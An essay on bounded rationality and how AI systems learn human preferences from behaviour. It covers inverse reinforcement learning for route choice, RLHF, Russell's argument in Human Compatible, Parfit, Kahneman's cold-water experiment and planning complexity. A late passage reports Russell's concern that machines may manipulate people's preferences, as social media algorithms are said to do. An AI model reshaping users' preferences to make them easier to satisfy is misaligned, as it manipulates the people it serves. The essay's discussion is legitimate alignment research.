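# Human bounded rationality and what it means for AI that learns preferences from people

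## Perfect rationality and the problem of learning from people

Bounded rationality is decision making with limited time, information and computing power. Economists and psychologists use the idea to describe people, who can rarely work out which of their options is best. It also matters in artificial intelligence, because some researchers want machines to learn what people want by observing what they do. Such a machine needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences produce behaviour. The simplest human model is perfect rationality, which assumes that the person has unlimited computing power and always takes the action with the highest expected satisfaction of their preferences. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that people fall so far short of this standard that a machine that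 assumed it would misread them.

A driver's choice of route illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a navigation system records a commuter who takes a slow road every morning while a faster one is open. She may like the slow road, since *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* reports that drivers care about tolls, stops, reliability, traffic lights and scenery. She may also have the times wrong, as the same paper reports that people systematically misperceive travel time. Or she may be driving out of habit, without thinking about the route. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* adds random variation to simulated routes to represent this mixture of personal preference, incomplete knowledge of the roads and irrational behaviour. That is enough for simulating traffic, but a system meant to help the commuter has to tell these causes apart, because it should leave her alone if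 she likes the road and tell her the true times if she has them wrong.

Drivers often don't take the fastest route. In *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, about 28 percent of recorded trips followed the fastest route exactly, and the share rose to about 38 percent when the researchers let a tenth of the route differ. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by researchers at Google, used far more data and found that the predicted fastest route exactly matched the driven one in about 39 percent of car trips worldwide. Those drivers had navigation switched on, so many probably saw a suggested route. Unaided drivers might take the fastest route less often.

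Trips alone do not show why a traveller passes over the quickest route. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) gives an example in which two travellers passed over a route that took 11.5 minutes, one of them for a route that took 12.6. The paper's model explains their choices by how long they thought the routes would take. It estimates that one traveller expected the chosen route to take 17.7 minutes and the quickest one 25.9, and that the other expected 12.0 and 18.3. The model inferred these perceived times from the trips. A model that assumed the same travellers preferred quieter streets might have fitted their choices equally well.

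### The perfectly rational agent

Decision theory gives these rival readings a common form. A preference is a ranking of one outcome over another, and utility is a number that measures how much a person wants an outcome. Most choices have uncertain results, so the theory weights each utility by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*), summed over all outcomes *s*,

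where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the person takes action *a*, and U(*s*) is the utility of that outcome.

Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes on nine days in ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, while the back road always takes 25. If the commuter cares only about travel time, the motorway has an expected utility of −(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60) = −24 and the back road −25, so she should take the motorway. Now suppose she has a train to catch. Only the 60-minute jam would make her miss it, and missing it is as bad as 50 more minutes in the car. The motorway's expected utility drops to −29, so the back road becomes the rational choice even though it is slower on average. An observer who didn't know about the train would think that taking the back road was a mistake.

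The formula rests on more than common sense. In the mid-twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. One axiom is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Russell stresses in *Human Compatible* that this result describes only people's choices and does not require them to do any arithmetic. For example, blinking when a finger approaches the eye is rational even though it involves no calculation.

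A drive is a series of choices, and researchers usually describe such a series as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (on a road map, the segments of road), a set of actions (the turns), and a probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. It also has a reward function *R*, a numerical statement of how good each step is for the person, which is the machine-learning counterpart of utility. A policy, π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The value of a policy from a starting state *s*₀ is the total reward that it can be expected to bring:

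V^π(*s*₀) = E[ Σ γ^t · R(*s*_t, π(*s*_t)) ], summed over the steps *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state. Adding up discounted rewards also assumes stationarity, which means that if two futures begin with the same event, the person ranks them the same way before and after it. Russell points out that an agent can be rational without satisfying stationarity, and that the assumption rules out preferences that change over time.

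A perfectly rational agent follows an optimal policy for its own reward function, however large the problem, but it need not know everything. A driver who meets an accident on the motorway chose rationally if the odds favoured the motorway when she set out. A driver who is wrong about travel times may reason perfectly and still choose the slower road. An observer must therefore know something about a person's beliefs to infer their preferences from their choices, even if the person reasons perfectly.

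### Two ways to learn from choices

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way, with behaviour as the input and a reward function as the output. Russell came to the idea in 1997, when he and two colleagues wanted to train a simulated insect and could not say what reward real insects pursue. He and Andrew Ng published one of the first algorithms in 2000. As Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the method takes the observed policy as given, assumes that it is optimal, and looks for reward functions that would make it so. Far too many qualify. A reward of zero for everything qualifies, because every route is then as good as every other. To pick one, the algorithm prefers the reward function under which the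 observed action beats the next-best action by the widest margin, added up over all states, and it also favours small rewards:

maximise over *R*: Σ [ Q(*s*, *a*₁) − max Q(*s*, *a*) ] − λ‖*R*‖, summed over all states *s*,

where *a*₁ is the observed action in state *s*, the maximum runs over all the other actions, Q is the value of taking an action and following the policy from then on, and λ sets the penalty on large rewards. The wide margin is a tie-breaker. Nothing in the behaviour shows that the person's real preferences are the ones with the widest margin.

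Many later methods work with probabilities instead. The system assigns a probability to each candidate reward function and updates it as it observes behaviour. In Russell's example, a passenger accepts a window seat without opening the seat map, and a robot concludes that she is probably indifferent to aisle seats or likes the window. To reach that conclusion, the robot has to assume that she probably noticed which seat she had and was probably not in a hurry. These assumptions are a small model of the passenger, and the conclusion is less reliable if they are wrong.

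*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* applies the approach to about 110 million recorded trips for training. The learned reward function predicted the exact route in about 50 percent of car trips worldwide, compared with 43 percent for travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. This improvement in prediction is weaker evidence about preferences, because the score counts any match with what drivers did, including common mistakes. One of the learned rewards clearly does not reflect a preference. In Nottingham, the map data marked a useful road as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes, and the system compensated by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward. The researchers accept that their system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want, even after they have filtered out poor trips.

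Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from a simpler kind of behaviour. They show a person two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its answers tend to score well. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and some newer variants skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. Here too the developers need a model of how people choose, and the usual one assumes that raters pick the better answer more often when the difference in quality is larger. A rater who picks a confident wrong answer because checking it would take an hour violates that assumption, and hiring more raters with the same reason not to check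 would not fix the problem.

### Russell's argument

In chapter 9 of *Human Compatible*, Russell moves from the limits of human minds to a demand on machines. Set out step by step, with the third of the principles that he proposes for beneficial machines as the starting point, the argument runs:

1. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences.
2. A perfectly rational agent maximises the expected satisfaction of its preferences over all the future lives it could lead.
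3. People cannot come near this standard.
4. People therefore often act against their own preferences.
5. A machine that learns preferences from behaviour must therefore understand the thinking that produces the behaviour.

Russell starts from behaviour because he thinks a preference with no effect on any choice, real or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. He defines behaviour very broadly, and in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) he includes inaction, commands, requests, artifacts and social structures. Premise 1 rules out less as more things count as behaviour, but it would still be false if a machine could learn what people want from some other source, such as their brains or their genes. *Human Compatible* comes close to such a case, with a robot that detects a woman's genetic predisposition to hate durian, a pungent fruit, when she has no idea whether she will like it. The premise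 probably still holds because of the word "ultimate", since somebody first had to learn which genes go with the dislike from what other people ate and said.

Premise 2 is a definition, so no experiment can refute it, but it may not apply. Someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain and pineapple to sausage has no best pizza, so there is no maximum to compare their choices with. Russell grants that a machine can satisfy only the consistent part of a person's preferences, and he supposes that adults have roughly consistent preferences over future lives. If they don't, the standard can't be applied to them. A critic might also reject it as the wrong standard for creatures whose thinking always takes time and effort.

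Russell argues from the size of the problem that people cannot come near perfect rationality. He puts the number of motor control choices in a lifetime at about twenty trillion, and he observes that people cannot find the right moves even on a chessboard. But some very large problems can be solved efficiently. A city map contains an astronomical number of routes, and a standard search algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Premise 3 would be false if living well had a similar structure, so that simple rules of thumb brought people close to the best life open to them. Chess is some evidence against this, since no human plays it perfectly despite its tiny board and exact rules.

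The step to premise 4 looks the least secure, at least on the chapter's evidence. Russell's example is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo after making at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, although he surely wanted to win. The example shows that people can act against their own preferences, but not how often they do so or how much they lose by it. Someone may fall far short of the best possible life and still choose sensibly among the options in view, and the traveller on the 12.6-minute route lost about a minute. Premise 4 would be false if most apparent mistakes reflected tastes or circumstances that the observer had missed, like the train in the commuter's case. It would be true but unimportant if nearly all the mistakes were as small as that minute.

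Russell supports premise 5 by arguing that a machine which assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. This is a good reason to drop the assumption, but it does not show that the machine needs psychology. A much cruder human model, in which people mostly choose well and sometimes slip at random, would avoid the same absurdity. *Human Compatible* reports a success that suggests such a model can be enough. Pieter Abbeel's software learned from expert pilots what they were trying to do with model helicopters, and then flew better than they did, because the pilots react slowly and keep making and correcting small errors. These errors probably scatter around the intended path, so a machine can average them out without a theory of the pilot's mind. Premise 5 would be false if human mistakes were generally of this sort, or if machines could get by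 with asking people and accepting correction. It is much stronger where people keep making mistakes in the same direction. A driver who always overestimates the time on the motorway will take the back road every morning, and observing her for longer will only make her seem to prefer it more strongly.

Russell does not expect machines to have a complete model of human cognition soon, and he notes that they lack the human brain that people use to simulate one another. He proposes instead to study the main ways people depart from rationality and to build methods that allow for them. His own theory still needs that work, because the mathematical results in the preceding chapter of the book, on machines that are provably beneficial to people, typically assume a rational human. Russell writes that the insights from these results still hold with some randomness in human behaviour, but that it is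 far from clear what happens with the complexities of real people.

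## Preferences over whole lives

The commuter with a train to catch prefers the back road only because of the train, and she wants the train because of what she will do when she arrives. Russell follows such reasons to their end by defining a person's preferences over complete future lives. He treats choices among smaller things, such as jobs, as indirect evidence of those preferences. His argument depends on this definition because people can fall short of their best life only if they have preferences over whole lives.

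### The two-films test

Russell states the definition as a thought experiment. A person watches two films, each showing a life she might lead, in so much detail that watching is like living it. He supposes that she could then say which life she prefers, or that she is indifferent. He admits that nobody can run this test, but he expects that in many cases she would clearly prefer one life long before the films had filled in every detail.

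Russell defines preferences over whole lives because everyday options are too vague to have preferences about. A careers counsellor asks Alice, who is about to leave school, whether she would rather be a librarian or a coal miner, and she says she isn't sure. She may not know whether coal dust would bother her more than book dust. She also can't work out how she would make the best of either career, and she doesn't know whether the local mine will stay open. In expected utility terms, "librarian" stands for a probability distribution over all the complete lives that begin with that job. Russell adds in a note that each distribution assumes Alice acts optimally from then on, so to rank the two jobs properly she would have to solve most of the problem of how to live. If she picks the mine, an observer sees only the combined effect of her tastes, her reasoning and her forecasts.

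Uncertainty about tastes differs from an inability to compute consequences. Russell has never eaten durian, and he can't work out by thought alone whether he would like it, but he could taste it and find out. When he compares two Go positions, he knows he wants to win, and the rules determine which position is better, but he can't calculate far enough ahead to see which one it is. A helper could give him some durian to try, or do the Go calculation for him. People can also be wrong about their tastes. Someone may refuse durian for years until a friend slips some into her fruit salad and she loves it.

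The films remove both kinds of uncertainty, because the viewer experiences each life and sees how it turns out. She then only has to compare them. Russell holds that this comparison has an answer "based on who you are now", just as there is already a fact about whether he will like durian. Basing the answer on who you are now causes trouble when a life changes the person who lives it.

Russell notes that if the only aim were to keep machines from causing a disaster, it would be enough to claim that adults can recognise a catastrophic life when someone describes it to them in detail. But his claim that people fall far short of the best life open to them also requires a ranking of the lives that are not catastrophic.

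### Adding up moments

It is easy to mistake the sum of rewards in a Markov decision process for a theory of what makes a life good. Russell traces the discounted sum to the economist Paul Samuelson, who put it forward in 1937 as a mathematically convenient hypothesis, and he remarks that naive uses of it seldom match what real people judge desirable. He imagines Harriet choosing between two sequences of momentary pleasure:

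[10, 10, 10, 10, 10] and [0, 0, 40, 0, 0].

The first adds up to 50 and the second to 40. Harriet may still prefer the second for its one marvellous moment, without making any mathematical error.

This single choice is still consistent with adding up rewards, because the numbers measure pleasure and a reward function can value pleasure unevenly. If a moment at 40 earns a reward of 60, a moment at 10 earns 10, and a moment at 0 earns nothing, the second sequence totals 60 and the first totals 50. But if Harriet cares only about the best moment of her life, no sum of rewards for single moments can represent her preferences. She is indifferent between [40, 40, 40, 40, 40] and [0, 0, 40, 0, 0], and a sum can reproduce this only if a moment at 40 earns the same reward as a moment at 0. The sum would then rate [0, 0, 40, 0, 0] no higher than [0, 0, 0, 0, 0], although she strongly prefers the life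 with the moment at 40.

A designer can avoid the problem by including the best moment so far in the description of the state and rewarding only improvements on it. Without discounting, the rewards are then 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 for Harriet's first sequence and 0, 0, 40, 0, 0 for her second, so each sequence's total is the value of its best moment. This works only if the designer already knows which features of a life's history matter to her.

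In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) goes further and argues that adding gives the wrong answer even when the numbers are right. He considers theories on which a life goes well to the extent that it fulfils the person's desires about it. A summative theory gives each desire a number, positive if it is fulfilled and negative if it isn't, and adds up the numbers. More intense desires get numbers further from zero. A global theory counts only her desires about some part of her life considered as a whole, or about her whole life.

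To choose between them, Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and neither is the desire unless you go an hour without the drug, when it becomes painful. He will give you ample supplies for life, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now. On a summative theory he has done you a great favour, because you will fulfil an intense desire every morning. Even if your wish to stay free of the drug were a hundred times as strong as one morning's craving, a few months of fulfilled cravings would outweigh it. Most people would refuse the offer, and Parfit thinks they would be right.

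Parfit argues that leaving out desires the person would prefer not to have doesn't fix the sum. Someone in agony would also prefer not to have her desire for it to stop, so on the revised theory her agony would not be bad for her. The global theory avoids this problem because you already took the cravings into account when you decided that you didn't want to be an addict.

The same conflict arises over the length of a life. Parfit compares fifty superb years with an unlimited number of years that are barely worth living. If a superb year counts for 100 and a drab one for 1, the drab life has the higher total after 5,000 years, yet he would choose the fifty superb years. A discount factor could keep the drab total small, but it would count later years for less merely because they come later. None of the theories of self-interest he discusses allows this.

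The drug case shows that the preferences we infer from behaviour depend on which choices we observe. A record of the addict's mornings shows a strong, regular desire that she always satisfies. Her global preference would show only in a choice about the addiction as a whole, such as signing up for a cure.

### Judging an experience afterwards

Judgements about whole stretches of life should overrule a sum of moments only if people are reasonably good at making them. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, found a case where they are not. Thirty-two male students at the University of California did two trials in painfully cold water. In the short trial, they held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenters warmed the water to about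 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The experimenters varied the order of the trials and left seven minutes between them. They then told the students there would be a third trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 students, or 69 percent, chose the long trial, which Russell slightly overstates as a "great majority". None of them would have chosen it if they had wanted as little pain as possible. The students had reported their discomfort continuously on a scale from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds the averages were almost the same, 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, and during the long trial's extra half-minute the average fell by 2.65. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, five chose the long trial and six chose the short one. In a replication without the continuous reports,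 24 of 37 students chose the long trial.

Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people judge an unpleasant episode mainly by its worst moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. The long trial had about the same worst moment as the short one and a better ending. On average the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but these judgments were only weakly related to their choices. The correlation between choosing a trial and remembering it as less uncomfortable was 0.80, while the correlation between students' choices and their comparisons of duration was 0.16.

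Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake because it violates temporal monotonicity, the principle that extra moments of pain can only make an episode worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treat this principle as a matter of logic. Russell is less sure it was a mistake. If Harriet has tried Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, he thinks it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because secret measurements showed that Coke gave her more pleasure. He also notes that memories are part of what makes an experience valuable. The memory of one wedding day can sustain a person through years of drudgery, so a judgement that favours good memories may be sensible.

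This is a fair defence of weddings, but it doesn't fit the cold-water experiment. In their comments, none of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone would have kept his hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. The person who refuses addiction has considered all those satisfied mornings and still doesn't want them, whereas the students seem not to have considered the extra half-minute. We have good reason to put a person's judgement of the whole above how the moments felt only if the person has considered those moments.

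Doctors face a practical version of the problem. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether a doctor should prolong a painful procedure by adding a milder ending so that the patient will judge the whole procedure less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma, though he thinks they may upset some ordinary assumptions about pain.

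The experiment also raises a problem for the two-films test, which has much the same design. The students went through two experiences and then said which they would rather have again. A viewer who has just watched two lives must also rely on her memory of them, and she might prefer the life with the longer illness because the illness eased at the end. The error doesn't require vivid memories of pain. In an earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people looked at another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less bad than 2-5-8, although the final 4 only adds five minutes of discomfort. Russell requires only that the films be detailed enough, but a sound version of the test would also have to show the two lives side by side and point out where one merely adds suffering to the other.

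### Whether one person can compare two lives

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), raises a different doubt. She asks the reader to imagine a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it. They tell you that it is wonderful, that modern vampires drink only the blood of farm animals, and that a mere human can't understand what it is like. Paul chose the example for its structure, which she also finds in the decision to have a first child and in a deaf person's decision about a cochlear implant. Her argument runs as follows:

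1. In a major personal decision, people want to choose by comparing what their life would be like under each option.
2. To do this rationally, they must assign a value to what each life would be like.
3. There are experiences that nobody can know without having them, so a person who hasn't had one can't assign it a value.
4. Some of these experiences also change what people care about, so those who recommend them speak from preferences that the person choosing doesn't have.
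5. In such cases people therefore can't choose rationally by comparing what the lives would be like.

Paul accepts that testimony and science provide some information, and that people could decide from statistics about how others have fared. She finds deciding this way unsatisfying because it removes people's own perspectives from decisions about their own futures. She advises people to choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become.

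Decision theory has a good answer to the third step. Paul describes a traveller in Thailand choosing between pineapple, which she likes, and durian, which she has never tasted, and argues that the value of tasting durian is in a sense undefined for her. But the traveller can use a value even if she is uncertain about it. Suppose half the people with tastes like hers love durian and half hate it, and that tasting it would be worth 10 to her if she loved it and −4 if she hated it. The expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so if pineapple is worth 5, she should order pineapple. She needs to know how likely she is to enjoy durian, and other people can help her with that even if they can't convey the taste.

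The fourth step is harder to answer. A vampire who rates her new life at 10 is using a vampire's scale, and a human who is appalled by the idea of drinking blood has no obvious reason to adopt that scale. Good statistics showing that vampires are content do not determine whose scale to use.

The part of the argument about ignorance doesn't undermine Russell's definition. A person can have a preference without knowing it, as with the durian she hasn't tasted, and the films are meant to give her the experience she lacks. But a film of a vampire's life would have to convey what it is like to love being a vampire, and it isn't clear that a human could take that in and still be the person whose preference the test was meant to find.

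David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised this difficulty in 1994 and 1995 against what philosophers call full-information accounts of a person's good. Parfit quotes an early version from Henry Sidgwick, on which a man's good is what he would now want if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. The two-films test applies this idea to two lives at a time. Sobel and Rosati objected that no single viewpoint can take in every life, because some lives depend on what the person living them has never known. For example, a viewer who has just lived through the life of a cheerful atheist can't feel the certainty of a nun whose faith has never wavered, and if she watches the nun's life first, it may colour the atheist's. Wiping her memory between the films would protect each experience but leave her with only notes to compare. Rosati also doubted that a person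 transformed by so much information would have any special authority over the original one.

The best reply is to drop the demand for a complete ranking. An emigrant or a former monk has lived two different lives and can often say which was better, even if the memory of the earlier one is imperfect. In the thought experiment, the viewer could see the films in both orders, and a verdict would count as a preference only if it was the same both times. (The students' choices did not depend on which cold-water trial came first.) If the verdict changed with the order, the lives would have no ranking. Alice might be unable to rank her best life as a nun against her best life as a physicist, yet place both above a life of heavy drinking. She would have no single best life, but the drinking would still be a mistake. Perfect rationality would then mean never choosing a life that ranks below another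 one open to her.

The problem with this reply is that the viewer who has watched lives A and B is not quite the same person as the viewer who has watched B and C, so their preferences may be inconsistent. Alice could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in the pizza problem. Russell's supposition that adults have roughly consistent preferences over future lives is therefore an empirical claim, and nobody can test it directly. It is probably true for large contrasts, such as a flourishing life against a wretched one, but seems much more doubtful for lives that would make Alice into different people.

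A fully informed person can also have very odd preferences. Parfit uses an example from the philosopher John Rawls, in which a man wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and adds that the man knows he could do important mathematics instead. Sidgwick abandoned his own formula because he thought some desires are irrational however well informed. But this objection concerns what is good for the man. It gives no reason to doubt that he prefers counting grass, and Russell's standard requires only preferences.

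### When preferences change

Some of the problems above arise because a person's life can change what she wants. Russell distinguishes this preference change from preference update, in which a person learns more about preferences she already has, as when she tastes durian. Preference change does not come from such evidence. In an extreme case, drugs or brain surgery might cause it. Russell finds it puzzling that anyone would choose to undergo such a change. If Harriet prefers A to B, and an experience would make her prefer B to A, then after the experience she would choose B, which is not what she wants now.

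He takes the classic example from Greek legend. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths on the rocks. He ordered his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. Most people think the crew should keep him tied up. Ulysses wants to live before he hears the song and presumably also once the ship has passed, so his wish at the mast conflicts with his preferences at every other time. The example therefore doesn't show that earlier preferences always win.

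Russell's medical example has no such majority. People's preferences about treatment and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they become seriously ill, and he asks which preferences doctors should respect if the patient is still of sound mind. A healthy woman might sign an instruction refusing a ventilator, then want one when she falls ill. Always following the earlier preference would mean letting her die against her present wishes. But always following the later one would mean approving any change that leaves people pleased with what they have become, whatever caused it.

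Parfit suggests comparing how strong the preferences are. He could spend the evening at a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would be glad of whichever he chose. If only the preference he ended up with counted, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He therefore counts the preferences he would have in both cases. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and extremely glad to have read the play, reading the play is the better way to spend the evening.

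This rule works well for an evening, but strong preferences can be manufactured. By this rule, making people fanatically devoted to whatever life they have would improve their lives enormously. Russell similarly worries that, for a machine that has to satisfy people's preferences, changing those preferences may be easier. He argues that social media algorithms already change users to make their clicks more predictable. Designers can't simply forbid machines to influence what people want, because any useful robot changes its owner's experiences and so is likely to change her preferences.

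Russell's tentative solution is to have machines learn meta-preferences, which are preferences about the processes that change preferences. He takes a wish to want less cake to be an ordinary preference for eating less cake, together with a wish for better self-control, so it doesn't qualify. He is thinking of someone who expects travel, debate or solitary reflection to improve her preferences, without knowing in advance how they will change. Harriet could then have a reason to accept a change, much as Paul's reader might want to find out who she will become. The Sirens' song and the addictive drug would presumably fail this test. But people can disagree about which processes are acceptable, as he admits, and meta-preferences can themselves change. The proposal is also little help in the case of the woman who wants the ventilator, because she didn't choose to be ill.

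There are two ways to keep a standard of perfect rationality if none of these answers is right. One is to tie it to the moment of choice, so that the best life is the one the person now prefers. This fits the films, with their appeal to who you are now, and Russell's proposal that machines should follow people's current preferences. Her choices can then always be judged against her present preferences, provided that those are consistent. But someone who foresees that her preferences will change has reason to restrict her later choices, and once her preferences change, she will have reason to remove those restrictions. She might spend much of her life undoing her own work, even though she is perfectly rational each time she chooses.

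The other way is to count one life as better than another only if the person would prefer it at every stage of both lives. This leaves many pairs of lives unranked, perhaps including life with and without a first child, but the rankings that remain are hard to dispute. Lee Sedol wanted to win before, during and after the game, so his losing move was a mistake whichever stage's preferences we use. But under this rule, a machine advising the woman about the ventilator would have no ranking to use.

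## How large the problem of choosing a life is

Suppose Alice, who couldn't choose between the library and the mine, does have a settled ranking of all the lives open to her. To be perfectly rational, she would still have to find the highest-ranked life. Russell argues that nobody could do this, because there are far too many lives to search. He estimates how many choices a life contains, then shows that even the fastest physically possible computer could get through very little of such a problem.

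### Twenty trillion commands

Russell counts choices at the level of the muscles, where every decision finally turns into movement. In an appendix to *Human Compatible* he supposes that the brain can send a new command about every tenth of a second to each of roughly 600 muscles. That makes

600 × 10 = 6,000 commands a second,

or about 20 million an hour, 200 billion a year and 20 trillion in a lifetime. He calls the rate a theoretical maximum. The lifetime is generous too, since 20 trillion commands at this rate take about a hundred years without sleep. Eighty years of sixteen-hour days would bring the total down to about 10 trillion, which makes no difference to the argument.

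The number of possible lives is much larger than the number of commands, and Russell doesn't work it out. In the simplest case, each command tells a muscle either to contract or to relax. Every further command then doubles the number of sequences, so 20 trillion commands allow

2^(20 trillion) ≈ 10^(6 trillion)

different sequences. Russell's figure for Go is more than 10^170 possible positions. That number would take up a few lines of print, while the number of command sequences has six trillion digits and would fill about two billion pages. The comparison is slightly unfair to Go, because a position is a single arrangement of the board and a sequence is a whole history. But even a game of 150 moves with 250 options at each move can go only about 10^360 different ways.

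Counting sequences also leaves out the need to react to what happens, which is why nobody fixes all her movements in advance. She needs a policy, which specifies an action for each situation she might face, and there are far more policies than sequences. Suppose she has two possible actions at each step and then sees one of two things happen. Over three steps there are 8 sequences of actions. A policy must specify her first action, her second action in each of 2 situations and her third in each of 4. That is seven choices between two actions, so there are 2^7 = 128 policies. Over ten steps there are 1,024 sequences and about 10^308 policies.

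### Eleven words

To show what such numbers mean for a search, Russell uses an imaginary computer described by the physicist Seth Lloyd. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) calculated how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if only the laws of physics limited it. A system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ logical operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², about 9 × 10^16 joules, so the limit is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. According to Russell, that is 10^33 times the speed of the fastest computer when he was writing.

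He reports that in a year this machine could list every possible sequence of English words up to eleven words long. He doesn't show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the machine performs about 1.7 × 10^58 operations. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^55 sequences of eleven words and 10^60 of twelve. At one operation per sequence, the machine would finish the eleven-word sequences but less than 2 percent of the twelve-word ones. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, it would reach thirteen words. Extra time hardly helps, because each additional word multiplies the work by the size of the vocabulary. Even in ten billion years, the machine would only reach thirteen words with the larger vocabulary.

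The same machine would get even less far with muscle commands. In a year it could list every possible sequence of 193 on-or-off commands, enough to cover about three hundredths of a second of one person's life.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the figure of twenty trillion, which is open to the fair objection that most muscle commands don't matter. When a Go player takes a stone from the bowl, for example, any stone will do. A life with only 194 yes-or-no decisions would already have too many combinations for the machine to try. Someone who makes one important yes-or-no decision a month for sixty years makes 720 of them, which can combine in about 10^217 ways.

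### Many lives, few comparisons

Trying every combination is often unnecessary. Suppose Alice faces forty yes-or-no choices, which allow about 10^12 possible lives. If the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others, she can settle them one at a time and find the best life with forty comparisons.

The problem stays easy if each choice affects only the value of the next one. There are then 39 pairs of neighbouring choices, with four combinations each, so 156 numbers describe the whole problem. Alice can start from the last choice and work backwards, noting the best way to continue after each option. But if the value of every choice depends on all the others in no regular pattern, she has to look at all trillion lives to be sure of finding the best one. The number of lives is the same in both cases, so the difference in difficulty comes from how the choices interact.

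Route finders rely on the same kind of structure. Russell notes that the United States has about ten million road intersections and that a phone can find the best route across the country in a few milliseconds. Once the algorithm has found the quickest way to Denver, it can discard every slower way there, along with every longer route that begins with one of them, so it doesn't need to compare complete routes.

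Russell warns that road maps are misleadingly small, and he gives the example of a company planning the movements of a hundred trucks. Each truck has ten million possible locations, so together the trucks have 10^700 possible arrangements. Even so, the problem is easy if each truck has its own deliveries and stays out of the others' way, because the company can then plan a hundred separate routes in less than a second. It becomes hard when any truck can take any delivery, because the best route for one truck then depends on what the others are carrying.

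Lives seem to contain both independent and connected choices. Alice can choose her toothpaste without thinking about her career, but her job, town and partner all affect one another. Russell's conclusion that she can't find the best life is plausible because of these connections, which his count of muscle commands doesn't measure.

### Why planning is hard

A better argument comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem's description gets longer. A method runs in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. With a cubic method, for example, doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. The work of trying every combination grows far faster, because each extra yes-or-no choice doubles it.

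The standard results concern Markov decision processes, the description of a series of choices in terms of states, actions and rewards. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, start from the favourable case, in which the person always knows which state she is in. Known methods then find an optimal policy in polynomial time. For a fixed number of steps, the usual method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end as Alice did with her forty choices. For each state *s* and step *t*, it computes the most reward that the person can expect from then on:

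V_t(*s*) = max over *a* of [ R(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · V_{t+1}(*s*′) ], summed over all next states *s*′.

Solving a problem with 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps takes about 2.5 million multiplications, although it has about 10^3495 policies. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that running many processors in parallel can speed up the calculation dramatically if every action has only one possible result, but most likely can't otherwise.

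Even this case is harder than it sounds. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) pointed out that an efficient solution in theory had not yet produced practical algorithms for solving large problems quickly. The guarantee also assumes that the states are listed one by one, which *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* contrasts with describing them concisely. Nobody has such a list for a life. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe Alice's situation, such as whether she has a degree and whether the mine is open, there are about 10^90 states, far too many for a method whose work grows in proportion to their number. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) reports that for some very succinct descriptions, no method can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial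 in the length of the description.

Alice also can't see everything that matters. She doesn't know whether the mine's owners plan to close it, or whether she has the beginnings of an illness. She has to act on the history of what she has seen, and the number of possible histories grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no observations can produce 1,024 histories, and forty can produce about a trillion.

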